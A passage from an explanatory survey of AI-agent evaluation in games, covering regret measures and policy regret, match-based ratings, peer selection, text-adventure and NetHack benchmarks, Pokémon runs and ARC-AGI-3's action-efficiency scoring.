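Park, Liu and colleagues also proposed a training objective, regret-loss, that needs no examples of correct actions. It samples several sequences and averages the model's regrets on them, giving more weight to the larger ones. This approximates the ideal of minimizing regret on the worst possible sequence, which would take too much computation to find. In one version, each regret R has weight Rᵏ. With regrets of 10 and 20, the weighted average is 16.7 for k = 1 and 19.4 for k = 4, so a higher k brings it closer to the worst regret in the sample.

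The paper proves that, for a very simple one-layer network, the best solution to this objective is a form of follow-the-regularized-leader. Small trained networks matched that algorithm on both sequences where GPT-4 had failed, but GPT-4 had lower regret in the repeated games. The inputs and outputs of these small networks are numbers, not language.

*Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents* (Park, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models. A model plays several runs of a task, and the trainers train it on the runs with the lowest regret, including the reasoning it wrote during them. They then repeat the process. This lowered regret in small open models and in GPT-4o mini. In a bandit, selecting runs this way could reward luck, since a run that happens to settle on the best arm immediately has the lowest regret. The paper nevertheless reports a better balance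 between exploring and exploiting.

There is little evidence on newer models. In *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers*, Anand, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models predict outcomes from the advice of several experts. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3-14B, which kept written notes between rounds, had higher regret than a small network trained for the task. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (Park and Ozdaglar, 2026) still describes keeping regret low as unsolved for current models, but the experiments it cites date from 2024 and 2025. None of this work tests a leading model of late 2026.

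### Zero regret and a third of the points

An agent can play badly and still have low hindsight regret, even when the regret is measured reliably. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Suppose the agent plays 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, a program that cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move.

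| Agent's play | Points | Best fixed action against the recorded moves | Regret in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | 104 | 0 |
| Alternate, cooperating first | 253 | 304 | 51 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 500 | 200 |
| Cooperate, but defect in round 100 | 302 | 500 | 198 |

The agent that always defects gets 5 points once and 1 point in each of the other 99 rounds. Its regret is 0, because no other strategy would score higher against its opponent's recorded moves of one cooperation and 99 defections. The agent that always cooperates earns almost three times as much but has a regret of 200, because defecting against 100 recorded cooperations would have earned 500. It could not actually have earned 500, since tit-for-tat would have stopped cooperating after the first defection.

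In any round, defecting earns 1 or 2 points more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does. The agent's regret in hindsight is therefore 2 points for every round in which both players cooperated, plus 1 for every round in which only the agent did. Park, Liu and colleagues found slowly growing regret in six types of game, including the prisoner's dilemma, where the model must have come to defect in nearly every round. If both players learn to defect, each earns about 1 point per round instead of the 3 they would earn if both cooperated.

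Under the theory, this isn't a failure. If every player's regret per round approaches zero, average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by switching to one fixed action while the others kept playing as before. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such equilibrium is for both players to defect. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that an agent must infer its opponent's strategy and consider later rounds to sustain a better outcome, and that an agent that looks only at the current payoff does neither.

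### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, had already identified the flaw. Hindsight regret imagines that the opponent responds to the agent's actual moves while the agent secretly plays something else. An agent can therefore get a low score by making the alternatives look bad, as the defector does by provoking tit-for-tat. They proposed policy regret, which lets the opponent respond to the alternative:

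P(T) = maxₐ Σₜ rₜ(a, …, a) − Σₜ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

Each payoff now depends on all the agent's moves up to that round. Against tit-for-tat, the best fixed action is to cooperate, which earns 300 points. The defector's policy regret is therefore 196 and the cooperator's is 0. The agent that defects only in round 100 has a policy regret of −2 because it earns 302 points, more than any fixed action.

Policy regret is harder to measure because it can't be calculated from the record of a game alone. For example, an opponent that cooperates once and then defects forever, whatever the agent does, would make the same moves as tit-for-tat against an agent that always defects. But always cooperating would earn only 3 points against this opponent, so the defecting agent's policy regret is 0, compared with 196 against tit-for-tat. To tell the two opponents apart, an evaluator has to play the opponent again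 with different moves. This is easy if the opponent is a short program. If it is a language model, the evaluator would need many games for each alternative because the model's replies vary, and a human opponent would remember the first game.

This regret is also harder to keep low. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that no algorithm can guarantee low regret against every opponent, since an opponent may punish the agent's first move for the rest of the game. If the opponent remembers only a limited number of rounds, an agent can keep its regret low by testing each action in blocks longer than that memory. Against tit-for-tat, ten cooperations after a defection earn 27 points, while ten defections after a cooperation earn 14. An agent that compared these blocks would correctly conclude that cooperating is better, while one that compared single rounds would choose defecting.

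The two kinds of regret don't always conflict. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) shows that both players can keep both kinds low if they use no-regret algorithms that adjust gradually. Tit-for-tat doesn't adjust gradually, because one move by the agent can completely reverse its behaviour. So whether hindsight regret is a fair score for an agent playing another language model depends on how that model reacts, which is usually unknown.

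### Ratings from matches

Most public leaderboards for games avoid these questions by letting models play each other and computing a rating from the results. In the Elo system, long used in chess, player A's expected score against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings, a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 200 points means an expected score of 0.76. After each game, a player's rating rises or falls in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores. TrueSkill, a system developed for matching players in competitive games, also tracks how uncertain each rating is. *TextArena* (2025), an open collection of text-based games, uses TrueSkill and starts every model with a rating of 25 and a standard deviation of 8.3. It had rated 283 models by the time of the paper, when it had about 57 games, and *Skill Issue* (2026)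 puts the number of games at over 100.

A model's rating depends on the pool of opponents. TextArena includes people as a rough reference point, but it groups them all under one entry called "Humanity", so a model rated above that entry has not necessarily beaten a good player.

Cycles cause a deeper problem. Suppose A beats B in 80 per cent of games, B beats C in 80 per cent, and C beats A in 80 per cent. If all pairs play equally often, each wins half its games and all three get the same rating, which wrongly predicts an even contest for every pair. If an exact copy of C then joins the pool, A's win rate drops to 40 per cent and B's rises to 60 per cent, so B ranks first although nobody's play has changed. Some rating methods avoid this by weighting opponents according to an equilibrium of the whole tournament, so that copies share a single weight.

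Kaggle Game Arena, which Google DeepMind and the competition site Kaggle launched in August 2025, began with chess. The models received the position as text and had no tools. The organizers, quoted by Chessdom, said the ranking was based on at least 40 games for each pair of models, although Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* had announced over a hundred. After 40 games without draws, a score of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, or about 110 Elo points. After 100 games, the margin is still about 70 Elo points. Results against other opponents narrow it, but only if the models don't form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

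The organizers also said that the chess games had no move validation, so a model could propose an illegal move. Anyone running such a test has to decide whether an illegal move loses the game, allows another try or is replaced by a random one. If it loses the game, a model that makes an illegal move 1 per cent of the time forfeits a third of its 40-move games. The rating then reflects both how well the model tracks the position and how well it plans.

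In February 2026, the arena added poker and Werewolf, a party game in which players with hidden roles try to expose liars. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* ranked Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash in the top two for Werewolf, and The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported that they led all the arena's rankings. These standings predate the leading models of late 2026. The Werewolf table gives an "Equilibrium Rating", presumably one of the methods that guard against copies and cycles.

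A model can also win with poor decisions. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) therefore scored every decision of three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters in five small games with hidden information, including two simple forms of poker. A program can compute a near-perfect equilibrium strategy for these games. In 38 combinations of model, game and opponent, the equilibrium strategy varied its action with the situation. In 10 of those, the model's action never varied with the situation. The models also stated what they believed about the opponent's hidden cards or moves. They put 39 to 53 per cent of their probability on a best response to that belief, compared with the 36 to 38 per cent expected by chance.

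These scores show where a model went wrong, which a rating can't do. But an equilibrium strategy in these games protects against the strongest possible opponent, so distance from it doesn't measure how well an agent exploits the weaknesses of its actual opponent.

### Choosing which peer to consult

In many uses, an agent works with other agents and must decide which one to ask. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, first modeled this choice as a bandit problem. An agent delegated 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two peers, which answered correctly with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5. In 30 runs per model, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to settle on one peer within a few rounds, often the worse one.

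The gap between the peers is small, so this mistake adds little regret. Delegating all 50 questions to the worse peer loses 5 correct answers on average. As in the five-armed bandit, the early commitment is easier to see in individual runs than in average regret.

The larger test used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two passages. Ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B each held a different passage, and only two passages were relevant. In each of five rounds per question, every agent chose a peer to consult and could then revise its answer. The agents saw how often they had consulted each peer and how often that peer had been right, and were instructed to balance exploration and exploitation. These agents had higher regret than agents that chose peers at random.

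Choi and colleagues attribute this to too little exploration, since agents often kept choosing a single peer. Relying on peers' past records may also have hurt the agents. The relevant passages went to different agents for each question, so a peer's record was a poor guide to whether it could help with the current one. Choi and colleagues propose MACE, which chooses peers with LinUCB, the contextual version of UCB, based on each peer's record and how much its answer differs from the agent's own. Using the same information the prompted agents had received, MACE had much lower regret than random choice.

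In another test, GPT-5 worked on hard science questions with three much smaller models and consulted one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, in 294 of 297 interactions. Qwen2.5-7B may well have been the best of the three, but GPT-5 had hardly tried the others.

Peers in these discussions also change, because each revises its answer after consulting someone. The study measures regret by comparing the chosen peer with the best one available at that moment, taking earlier choices as given. If an agent's earlier choices left the whole group with worse answers, its regret doesn't include that loss, just as a defector's regret against tit-for-tat doesn't include the cooperation lost by defecting.

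## Text adventures and NetHack: known games and generated ones

A text adventure is a single-player game in which the player reads a description of a room, types a command such as "open mailbox" and reads what happens, often for hundreds of turns. The player has to explore a map to find most of the information they need. Test designers can use commercial adventures written by people, which have clever puzzles but also published solutions, or have a program generate new ones, which no model can have memorised but which are usually plainer. NetHack, an old game that builds a new dungeon for every player, is an unusually hard generated game.

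### From TextWorld to TextQuests

TextWorld, which Microsoft researchers released in 2018, generates small houses with keys, containers and simple errands. Jericho (2020) connects a program to existing text adventures, including *Zork I*. ALFWorld (2021) has the player do household chores, such as finding an object and putting it where it belongs, and ScienceWorld (2022) has the player do experiments from school science. The designers mostly intended these games for systems that would train on them, not for general-purpose models that read the instructions and start playing.

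*TALES* (2025), also from Microsoft, brought these collections together and tested language models on them. The models did well on generated games, but even the best scored below 15 per cent on games that people wrote for entertainment.

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) uses only human-written games. It includes 25 adventures by Infocom, the company that led the genre in the 1980s. Some take people more than 30 hours to finish.

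### How a game becomes a benchmark

A text adventure already has a parser, which turns typed commands into actions. In TextQuests, the model writes brief reasoning and one command per step, without a list of options. Some other tests list the permitted actions, which reduces wasted commands but can give a puzzle away by showing a command, such as "turn bolt with wrench", that the player would otherwise have to think of.

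The original games' scoring is harder to reuse. Infocom's games award points partly to reward exploration or encourage replaying. *The Witness* has as many as 30 endings, and a player can finish it without the maximum score. Phan and colleagues therefore labelled checkpoints in each game, such as puzzles the player must solve. An agent's progress in a game is the highest percentage of checkpoints it has completed at any point in the run, and the benchmark score is the average progress over the 25 games.

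Each run lasts at most 500 steps. Phan and colleagues tried 800 steps with five models and call the extra progress minimal. That is fair for GPT-5, which rose from 37.8 to 41.2 per cent, but the smaller GPT-5 mini improved by a third, from 15.9 to 21.1 per cent. The 500-step limit lowers the scores of slow agents more than those of fast ones.

The harness saves the game after every command, and the agent can return to any earlier step. Human players save their games too, but this makes exploration less risky. An agent can drink an unknown potion, die, go back one step and still have the result in its history. Since progress is measured by the best point reached, the agent loses only the steps it used. In a bandit problem, by contrast, an agent can't recover the reward it loses by choosing a bad arm. The ability to go back raised the progress of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by more than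 10 per cent, and that of the weaker Grok 3 mini by 6 per cent.

Each model plays once with hints and once without. The hints are Infocom's official booklets, which answer questions about each puzzle in stages, from vague to fairly explicit, but don't list the commands that finish the game. The prompt includes the booklets' full text.

The harness gives the agent the complete history, which can exceed 100,000 tokens (word fragments), but no notes, summaries or maps. OpenAI's o3 read 471 million tokens in its 25 games without hints, or about 38,000 per step. Agents still lose track, even though the history contains everything they need to remember. In *Wishbringer*, most models climbed a cliff and then couldn't get down, although they only had to reverse the directions they had just taken. In *Zork I*, models misremembered where they had dropped a matchbook.

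### Scores at launch

| Model | Progress without hints | Progress with hints | Games finished with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 4 |
| o3 | 30.9% | 60.4% | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8% | 37.5% | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.9% | 42.1% | 1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.8% | 7.7% | 0 |

Without hints, none of the 22 models finished any of the 25 games. With hints, they finished 28 of 550.

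Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 made almost the same progress without the hint booklet, but with it Gemini gained 37 points and GPT-4.1 gained 15. GPT-5 mini trailed GPT-4.1 without hints but overtook it with them. The two modes seem to test different things, since an agent with the booklet still has to recognize when a hint applies.

Small differences in the table mean little, since each model played each game once per mode. Without hints, GPT-5 averaged 3.9 points more than Claude Opus 4.1, a total of 97.5 points over 25 games. A single game that GPT-5 nearly finished and Claude barely started would account for the whole difference.

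These scores are from 2025 and almost certainly understate what the leading models of late 2026 can do. The models in the table lost track of what was happening in long histories, and newer models work reliably over much longer tasks. It is harder to guess how much this will help with 1980s puzzles, some of which are deliberately unfair.

### What a memorised walkthrough is worth

People have been publishing solutions to Infocom's games for about forty years, so a large model's training data very probably include some. The TextQuests prompt also names the game, which identifies the solution to recall.

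An evaluator could look for such contamination in several ways, none of them conclusive. The simplest is to show the model the opening of a game, outside the test, and ask for the commands that follow. A close match with a published walkthrough is suspicious, unless any sensible player would try the same commands. Better evidence comes from commands that use information the agent hasn't yet seen. For example, an agent might enter the right four-digit code before finding the note that contains it, which a guess would achieve only once in 10,000 tries. Picking up a wrench before finding the bolt isn't evidence of contamination, because players routinely pick up objects before they know what they're for.

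Evaluators can also change a game's codes and move its objects to see whether the score falls. *Look Before You Leap* did this with ALFWorld, and a model trained only to complete the tasks got much worse. But a lower score can come from rigid habits rather than memorised solutions, so it shows that an agent depends on the familiar version but doesn't explain why.

TextQuests offers some indirect evidence that what the models remembered of the walkthroughs wasn't enough to make hints redundant. All 22 models gained from a hint booklet, and GPT-5's progress nearly doubled. An agent that already knew the solutions, and could use them, would have gained little.

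A model can know a game's walkthrough and still fail to finish the game, because a walkthrough is a long sequence of commands that works only from the right starting state. At 99 per cent accuracy per command, a model recalls a whole 300-command solution in only 5 per cent of attempts. Saved games help only if the agent notices where it went wrong. Some games also involve chance. In *Zork I*, a thief steals things, so a player following instructions may find that the next object on the list is gone. The player then has to work out how the situation differs from the one in the instructions, which takes about the same skill as playing without them.

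So a model's high score on a known game may come partly from remembering it from training, but a low score is still informative because the model did poorly despite any such help.

### Counting what an agent finds

Progress through a game mixes exploring with solving puzzles. *Look Before You Leap* also measured exploring on its own. It placed agents in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextCraft, a game of crafting objects from hidden recipes, for up to 100 steps. They had no task except to explore and gather useful information. For each world there was a list of M checkpoints, such as places an agent can reach, important objects, and actions that work only under certain conditions. The score is

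coverage = (number of checkpoints reached, observed or otherwise verified) / M

The table shows averages across the three worlds. The last column shows by how many percentage points Qwen3-4B's success rate on later tasks changed when the model received the explorer's findings.

| Explorer | Steps used | Coverage | Effect on later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tasks | 9 | 12.6% | −1.2 |
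| Qwen3-4B | 43 | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 31 | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62 | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Low coverage can come from stopping early or from revisiting the same states, and the step counts help distinguish them. GPT-4.1 stopped with almost two thirds of its step budget unused, so its 49.3 per cent coverage reflects when it stopped as much as its skill. Llama 3.1 8B used nearly all 100 steps in ScienceWorld and still found only a third of the checkpoints. To measure skill alone, an evaluator would have to make every agent use the full budget, although knowing when to stop is arguably part of exploring well.

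Reinforcement training on tasks raised Qwen2.5-7B's success at ALFWorld's chores from 54.4 to 94.4 per cent, but when the trained model had no task, it stopped after about nine steps on average. Its training had not rewarded exploration. When one rollout in six rewarded coverage instead, success at tasks also improved a little. Qwen3-4B's average rose from 73.9 per cent with task training alone to 77.2 with the mixture, and to 79.5 when the model could explore first. The 3-point gap between the two kinds of training could shrink or grow if someone repeated them, but the mixture did better for both models and in all three worlds.

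The failed runs suggest a reason. After task training alone, the agent repeated an earlier action 63 per cent of the time, often one the game had already rejected, and never recovered from an error. After training on the mixture, it repeated itself 25 per cent of the time and recovered from about a fifth of its errors.

Coverage is also imperfect because it counts a checkpoint as soon as it appears in the agent's observations, even if the agent ignores it.

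### Asking the agent what it saw

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, tested the missing part with a quiz. Their method, Task2Quiz, works as follows:

1. A program builds a TextWorld house with between 3 and 20 rooms, locks 40 per cent of its doors or containers, and adds useless keys and other distractions.
2. It picks a small set of errands that together lead through every room the agent can reach and involve every object it can interact with. At each stage it adds the errand that covers the most new ground.
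3. The agent carries out the errands.
4. The agent answers questions about the house: where things are, which rooms connect and in which direction, which key fits which lock, and whether things are open or locked.

A program built each house, so it can supply all the correct answers, and no person or model has to grade the responses. There are 30 houses, 224 errands and 1,967 questions.

GPT-5.1 completed the most errands (68.8 per cent) but answered only 50.2 per cent of the quiz questions correctly. Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model, completed half as many errands (34.4 per cent) but answered 58.6 per cent of the questions correctly. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to complete tasks is distinct from its knowledge.

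The conclusion is plausible, but the scoring rule may account for part of the gap. An agent that never entered the kitchen has not seen the apple there, so the program marks the question as unanswerable for that agent. The quiz score is the share of all questions answered correctly, so an agent could stand still for the whole run, answer "can't tell" to nearly every question, and come close to full marks. Qwen3-32B failed most of its errands and presumably saw less of the houses, so "can't tell" was the right answer to more of its questions. The same effect could explain why the quiz score of another model, GLM-4.6, hardly fell in larger houses while its success at errands dropped steeply from 100 per cent. Separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions would show whether the scoring rule has this effect.

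Agents did worst on the questions about matching keys and hidden states, which require trying things out. Liu and colleagues infer that too little exploration is the main bottleneck. That seems hard to reconcile with the rule about unanswerable questions, which is meant to keep unexplored places from lowering the score. The low scores may instead come from agents that guessed a box was closed without ever having tried it.

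The clearest result is that agents did worse at errands with any of three add-on systems that store and retrieve selected memories than with the plain history. DeepSeek V3.2 completed 63.8 per cent of them with the full history and between 43.3 and 54.5 per cent with the add-ons. A few numbers can summarize a five-armed bandit but not a house. *S³Gym* (2026) lets agents practise seven text-based games before testing them in stricter settings. It likewise found that summaries helped when a few strategic rules could capture the experience, and that raw history often did better when success depended on exact details.

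### BALROG: six games from simple to nearly impossible

All the questions in Task2Quiz concern houses that no model can have seen before. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) relies on the same protection for a much wider range of games. Its six existing environments generate their levels procedurally, so an agent is unlikely to meet the same level twice.

| Environment | What the agent does | Turns needed | Time for people to master |
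|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | Follows instructions such as "go to the blue ball" on a grid | About 10 | Seconds |
| TextWorld | Searches houses and cooks | About 100 | Minutes |
| Crafter | Gathers materials, makes tools and survives | About 1,000 | Hours |
| Baba Is AI | Changes the rules by pushing words around | About 100 | Hours |
| MiniHack | Completes short tasks in NetHack's world | About 100 | Hours |
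| NetHack | Explores and survives a dungeon of some 50 levels | 10,000 to 100,000 | Years |

In BabyAI, Baba Is AI and MiniHack, a run scores 100 for success and 0 for failure. TextWorld and Crafter give partial credit for each subtask or milestone. The overall score is the average across all six environments, so it has the usual problems of combining results from unlike environments.

Paglieri and colleagues also list the skills each game requires, as *SmartPlay* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) had done earlier. SmartPlay used six games, from a two-armed bandit and rock-paper-scissors to Crafter and Minecraft, and described each as a test of some of nine abilities, such as planning ahead, spatial reasoning and understanding randomness. A model's scores were meant to show which abilities it lacked, but six scores can't determine nine unknowns, even if each game's difficulty were simply the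 sum of its demands on each ability.

The skills BALROG lists for its games overlap even more. All six games need navigation and exploration, so comparing the games can't isolate either skill. The same three games require both long-term planning and discovering how the world works. MiniHack and NetHack need the same listed skills, though MiniHack takes people hours and NetHack takes them years. Such a list helps readers understand what a game involves, but it can't be used to identify which skills an agent lacks.

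### A percentage for a game almost nobody finishes

To win NetHack, a player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it out. Death is permanent, and most characters die early. If a benchmark counted only wins, every language model would score zero. NetHack also awards points, but they are a poor measure of progress.

BALROG measures how deep the agent got (its highest dungeon level, from 1 to 50) and how strong its character became (its highest experience level, from 1 to 30), according to the *BALROG* page in the research organization Epoch AI's collection of benchmark results. Each level is converted to a percentage using records of human games, and a level is worth more if a larger share of the people who reached it went on to win. The higher of the two percentages counts.

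On this scale, a score of 1.5 per cent means that the agent got about as far as people who had a 1.5 per cent chance of winning, not that it covered 1.5 per cent of the dungeon. Most people who reach the early levels lose, so those levels all earn very low scores, and the scale barely distinguishes an agent that dies on the second level from one that dies on the fourth.

The measure also assumes that an agent at a given depth is in the same position as a person there. People usually go down when their characters are strong enough. An agent can run for every staircase it sees, reach a deep level with a weak character, and get a percentage based on players who were much better prepared. Paglieri and colleagues' measure is still more useful than a row of zeros, but a rising score is worth checking against the characters' experience levels.

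### Launch results, in words and in pictures

BALROG has two versions. In the first, the agent reads a description of its surroundings, such as a wall five steps ahead. In the second, it also receives an image of the current state. For MiniHack and NetHack, the agent also gets a map drawn in text characters in both versions. The table gives average scores from late 2024.

| Model | Text only | Text and image |
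|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.6 | 35.5 |
| GPT-4o | 32.3 | 22.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 27.3 | 21.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.0 | 25.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.4 | 15.4 |

GPT-4o scored 10 points lower with images added to the text, although they shouldn't hurt, since the agent can ignore them. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored higher with images, but probably not because of them. Google's servers wrongly flagged the TextWorld prompts as unsafe, so Gemini scored zero there in the text version. TextWorld has no pictures, so the image average presumably covers only the other five games. Without the zero, Gemini's text average would be 25.2, almost the same as its image score. Leaving out TextWorld would explain GPT-4o's whole drop only if GPT-4o had scored 81 there, which seems unlikely.

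The harness also limited the agents by showing them only the last 16 observations, whereas TextQuests keeps the full history. In one TextWorld task, agents searching a house for a coin returned to rooms they had already visited and missed others. Paglieri and colleagues describe this as a weakness in exploration, but an agent that can't see what it did 17 steps ago can't reliably know where it has been. On the grid maps of Park and colleagues, supplying a list of visited cells removed most such errors. People who submit results to BALROG's leaderboard are allowed to change the length of the history.

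On NetHack, OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest, at 1.57 per cent, nearly three times as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Many deaths were further cases of the knowing-doing gap, in which models fail to act on what they know. Models often ate rotten food or left the dungeon soon after the start, which ends the game. When asked about these actions in a separate conversation, the same models correctly described them as fatal or dangerous. Some died of overeating although the prompt warned against it.

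The scores have risen since then. The results site Wizwand, in its entry for Paglieri and colleagues, lists 6.8 per cent for NetHack and 40 per cent for MiniHack, apparently the highest figures it has collected. The NetHack figure is more than four times o1-preview's, though human players who reach the corresponding stage still rarely win. The MiniHack figures may not be comparable over time, because the original paper has five MiniHack tasks and Epoch AI counts four. The leaderboard also accepts new ways of prompting an existing model, so the best score can rise without any model improving.

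### What generation removes and what it leaves

NetHack generates a new dungeon for every run, so memorising levels doesn't help. But the rules are the same in every game, and players have written strategy guides over several decades. A model that has read them starts with knowledge that takes people years to collect. For many purposes this is fine, because the agent is meant to use what it has read, but a good NetHack score can't show that it worked out the rules by experiment. Testing that would require a game whose rules are also new, which is the idea behind games without instructions, such as those in ARC-AGI-3.

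Generated levels also resemble each other because the same program makes them. Training on other tasks from the same source raised Qwen2.5-7B's ALFWorld score to 94.4 per cent. The model had learned what that kind of household is like, and results in the edited households showed how narrow such learning can be. A developer can train a model on millions of generated levels without breaking any rule about leaked test questions, but the resulting score is weak evidence of how the model would perform in unfamiliar environments.

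An agent might also learn a game during the test. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) had AI systems play the complex board game *Earthborne Rangers* repeatedly and found little evidence that they learned from their mistakes. In *S³Gym*, however, practice helped some models in some games. Benchmarks that start every run with an empty history, as BALROG does, can't detect this kind of learning.

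### Why a finished Pokémon game isn't a score

In 2025, the best-known tests of agents in games were live broadcasts. Anthropic had Claude play *Pokémon Red*, a children's adventure game from the 1990s, and an independent developer set up Google's Gemini to play *Pokémon Blue*, which is nearly the same game. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished in May, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck partway. Many viewers saw the two runs as a contest between the models.

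However, the two had different harnesses. Phan and colleagues point out that such runs often depend on software built for the game, including pathfinding tools, automatic summaries of the history, or a notepad outside the model. Finding a route past obstacles is one of the hardest parts of Pokémon for a language model, so an agent that can get the route from a program has an easier task. A developer who watches the agent get stuck can also improve the harness and let the agent continue, so the final result partly reflects the developer's problem-solving.

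A single success is weak evidence of reliability. An agent that finishes only one attempt in ten may still finish the one that people watch, and successful runs attract far more attention than abandoned ones. Pokémon is also among the best-documented games, so memorised guides may help with anything from the order of the towns to each opponent's weaknesses.

The broadcasts showed that a language model with the right support could keep working towards a distant goal for weeks, and they made its typical mistakes visible to anyone who watched. Anthropic's comparison came closer to a measurement, because it ran successive Claude models on the same game. An early model never left the house where the story begins, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three of the eight badges. A benchmark would need a harness that is fixed before the first run and used for every model, and enough repeated runs to show how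 much the results vary. Since a complete game can take tens of thousands of actions, the number of steps to each badge would be a more practical score than whether the agent finishes.

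## ARC-AGI-3: scoring against human action counts

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 puzzle games that a small studio invented for the test, so an agent doesn't start out knowing the rules, as it could in NetHack from having read a guide. The games come without instructions or a stated goal, and the agent has to work out the controls, the rules and how to win by acting. Its score compares the number of actions it takes with the number that people took when they first played the same game.

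The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Chollet had introduced the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In that test and its successor, the test taker saw a few solved examples of a grid puzzle and had to solve one more, so all the information was available from the start, whereas an agent in ARC-AGI-3 has to gather it.

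### Games without instructions

The Foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes each game as a series of levels on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player sees the grid, takes one action and sees what changed. Nothing moves between actions, so quick reactions don't help. A game uses some or all of seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. A click has 4,096 possible targets, so some games offer thousands of moves at every step.

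A language model receives the grid as text. Its prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", then explains how to reply, but gives no hint of the win condition. Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness*, a malformed structured reply leads to a retry. Retries don't count as actions, so formatting errors carry no penalty, unlike illegal moves in some chess tests.

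The designers tried to make games in which only knowledge that nearly everyone has would help. Players may need to understand that objects persist, that shapes can be symmetrical, that things fall, or that some objects pursue goals. They never need letters, numbers or conventions such as green meaning "go". The games have names such as ls20, which provide no clues. To check that two games differ enough, the designers look for a single program that solves both. If it is less than half the combined length of two separate solutions, the games are probably too similar.

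Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine several mechanics the player has already met.

The 135 games fall into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games, which means sending those games to the companies' servers. It keeps the other 55 fully private and uses them for its annual competition.

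### Random players and human testers

Before accepting a game, ARC Prize checks that a random player is unlikely to win it. In one check, a random player takes a million steps and must not complete any level after the first. In another, a program maps the states that a level can reach and the actions that connect them, then uses the map to calculate or bound a random player's chance of winning. The limit is 1 in 10,000. First levels can exceed it, but they count least towards the score. In the first level of ls20, the chance is exactly 1 in 355.

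These checks rule out success by luck, but not by systematic search. The winner of a preview competition in summer 2025 was a small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the screen. Without planning, it completed 18 levels across three hidden games and scored 12.58 per cent.

ARC Prize also tested the games on members of the public in San Francisco. Participants got $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. About ten people tried each game. Each person had one attempt at a game and was asked to finish after 20 minutes, with a hard limit of 30. A game qualified only if at least two people completed every level. The studio tested 414 candidate games this way, and about a third ended up in the benchmark.

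ARC Prize says people can solve 100 per cent of the games. Each game was solved by at least one tester, but the typical tester did much worse. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the counts for each of the 25 public games, including those below.

| Game | People who played | People who solved it |
|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 |
| ls20 | 13 | 6 |
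| lp85 | 54 | 15 |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 |
| All 25 public games | 342 | 145 |

Overall, 42 per cent of attempts succeeded. The average of the 25 games' solve rates is slightly higher, at 45 per cent, because lp85 had so many players. Only six of the games had a solve rate above 50 per cent.

Many of the failures were probably people giving up. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, and $5 is a weak incentive to persist with a puzzle that is going badly. But ARC Prize also excluded people who rushed through games with little effort, which raises the solve rate. The 42 per cent solve rate therefore doesn't measure what people could do with enough patience, but it does mean that "humans score 100 per cent" isn't true of ordinary people.

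### From action counts to a score

ARC Prize calls its score relative human action efficiency. For each level, it ranks the people who completed the level by how many actions they took. The baseline h is the median person's count, or the slower of the two middle people if the number is even. If the agent completes the level in a actions, then according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*

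level score S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

An unfinished level scores 0. The score for a game is an average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2 and so on. It can't exceed the share of the total weight that belongs to completed levels:

game score = min( Σ l over completed levels / Σ l over all levels, Σ l × Sₗ / Σ l over all levels )

The total is the plain average over all games.

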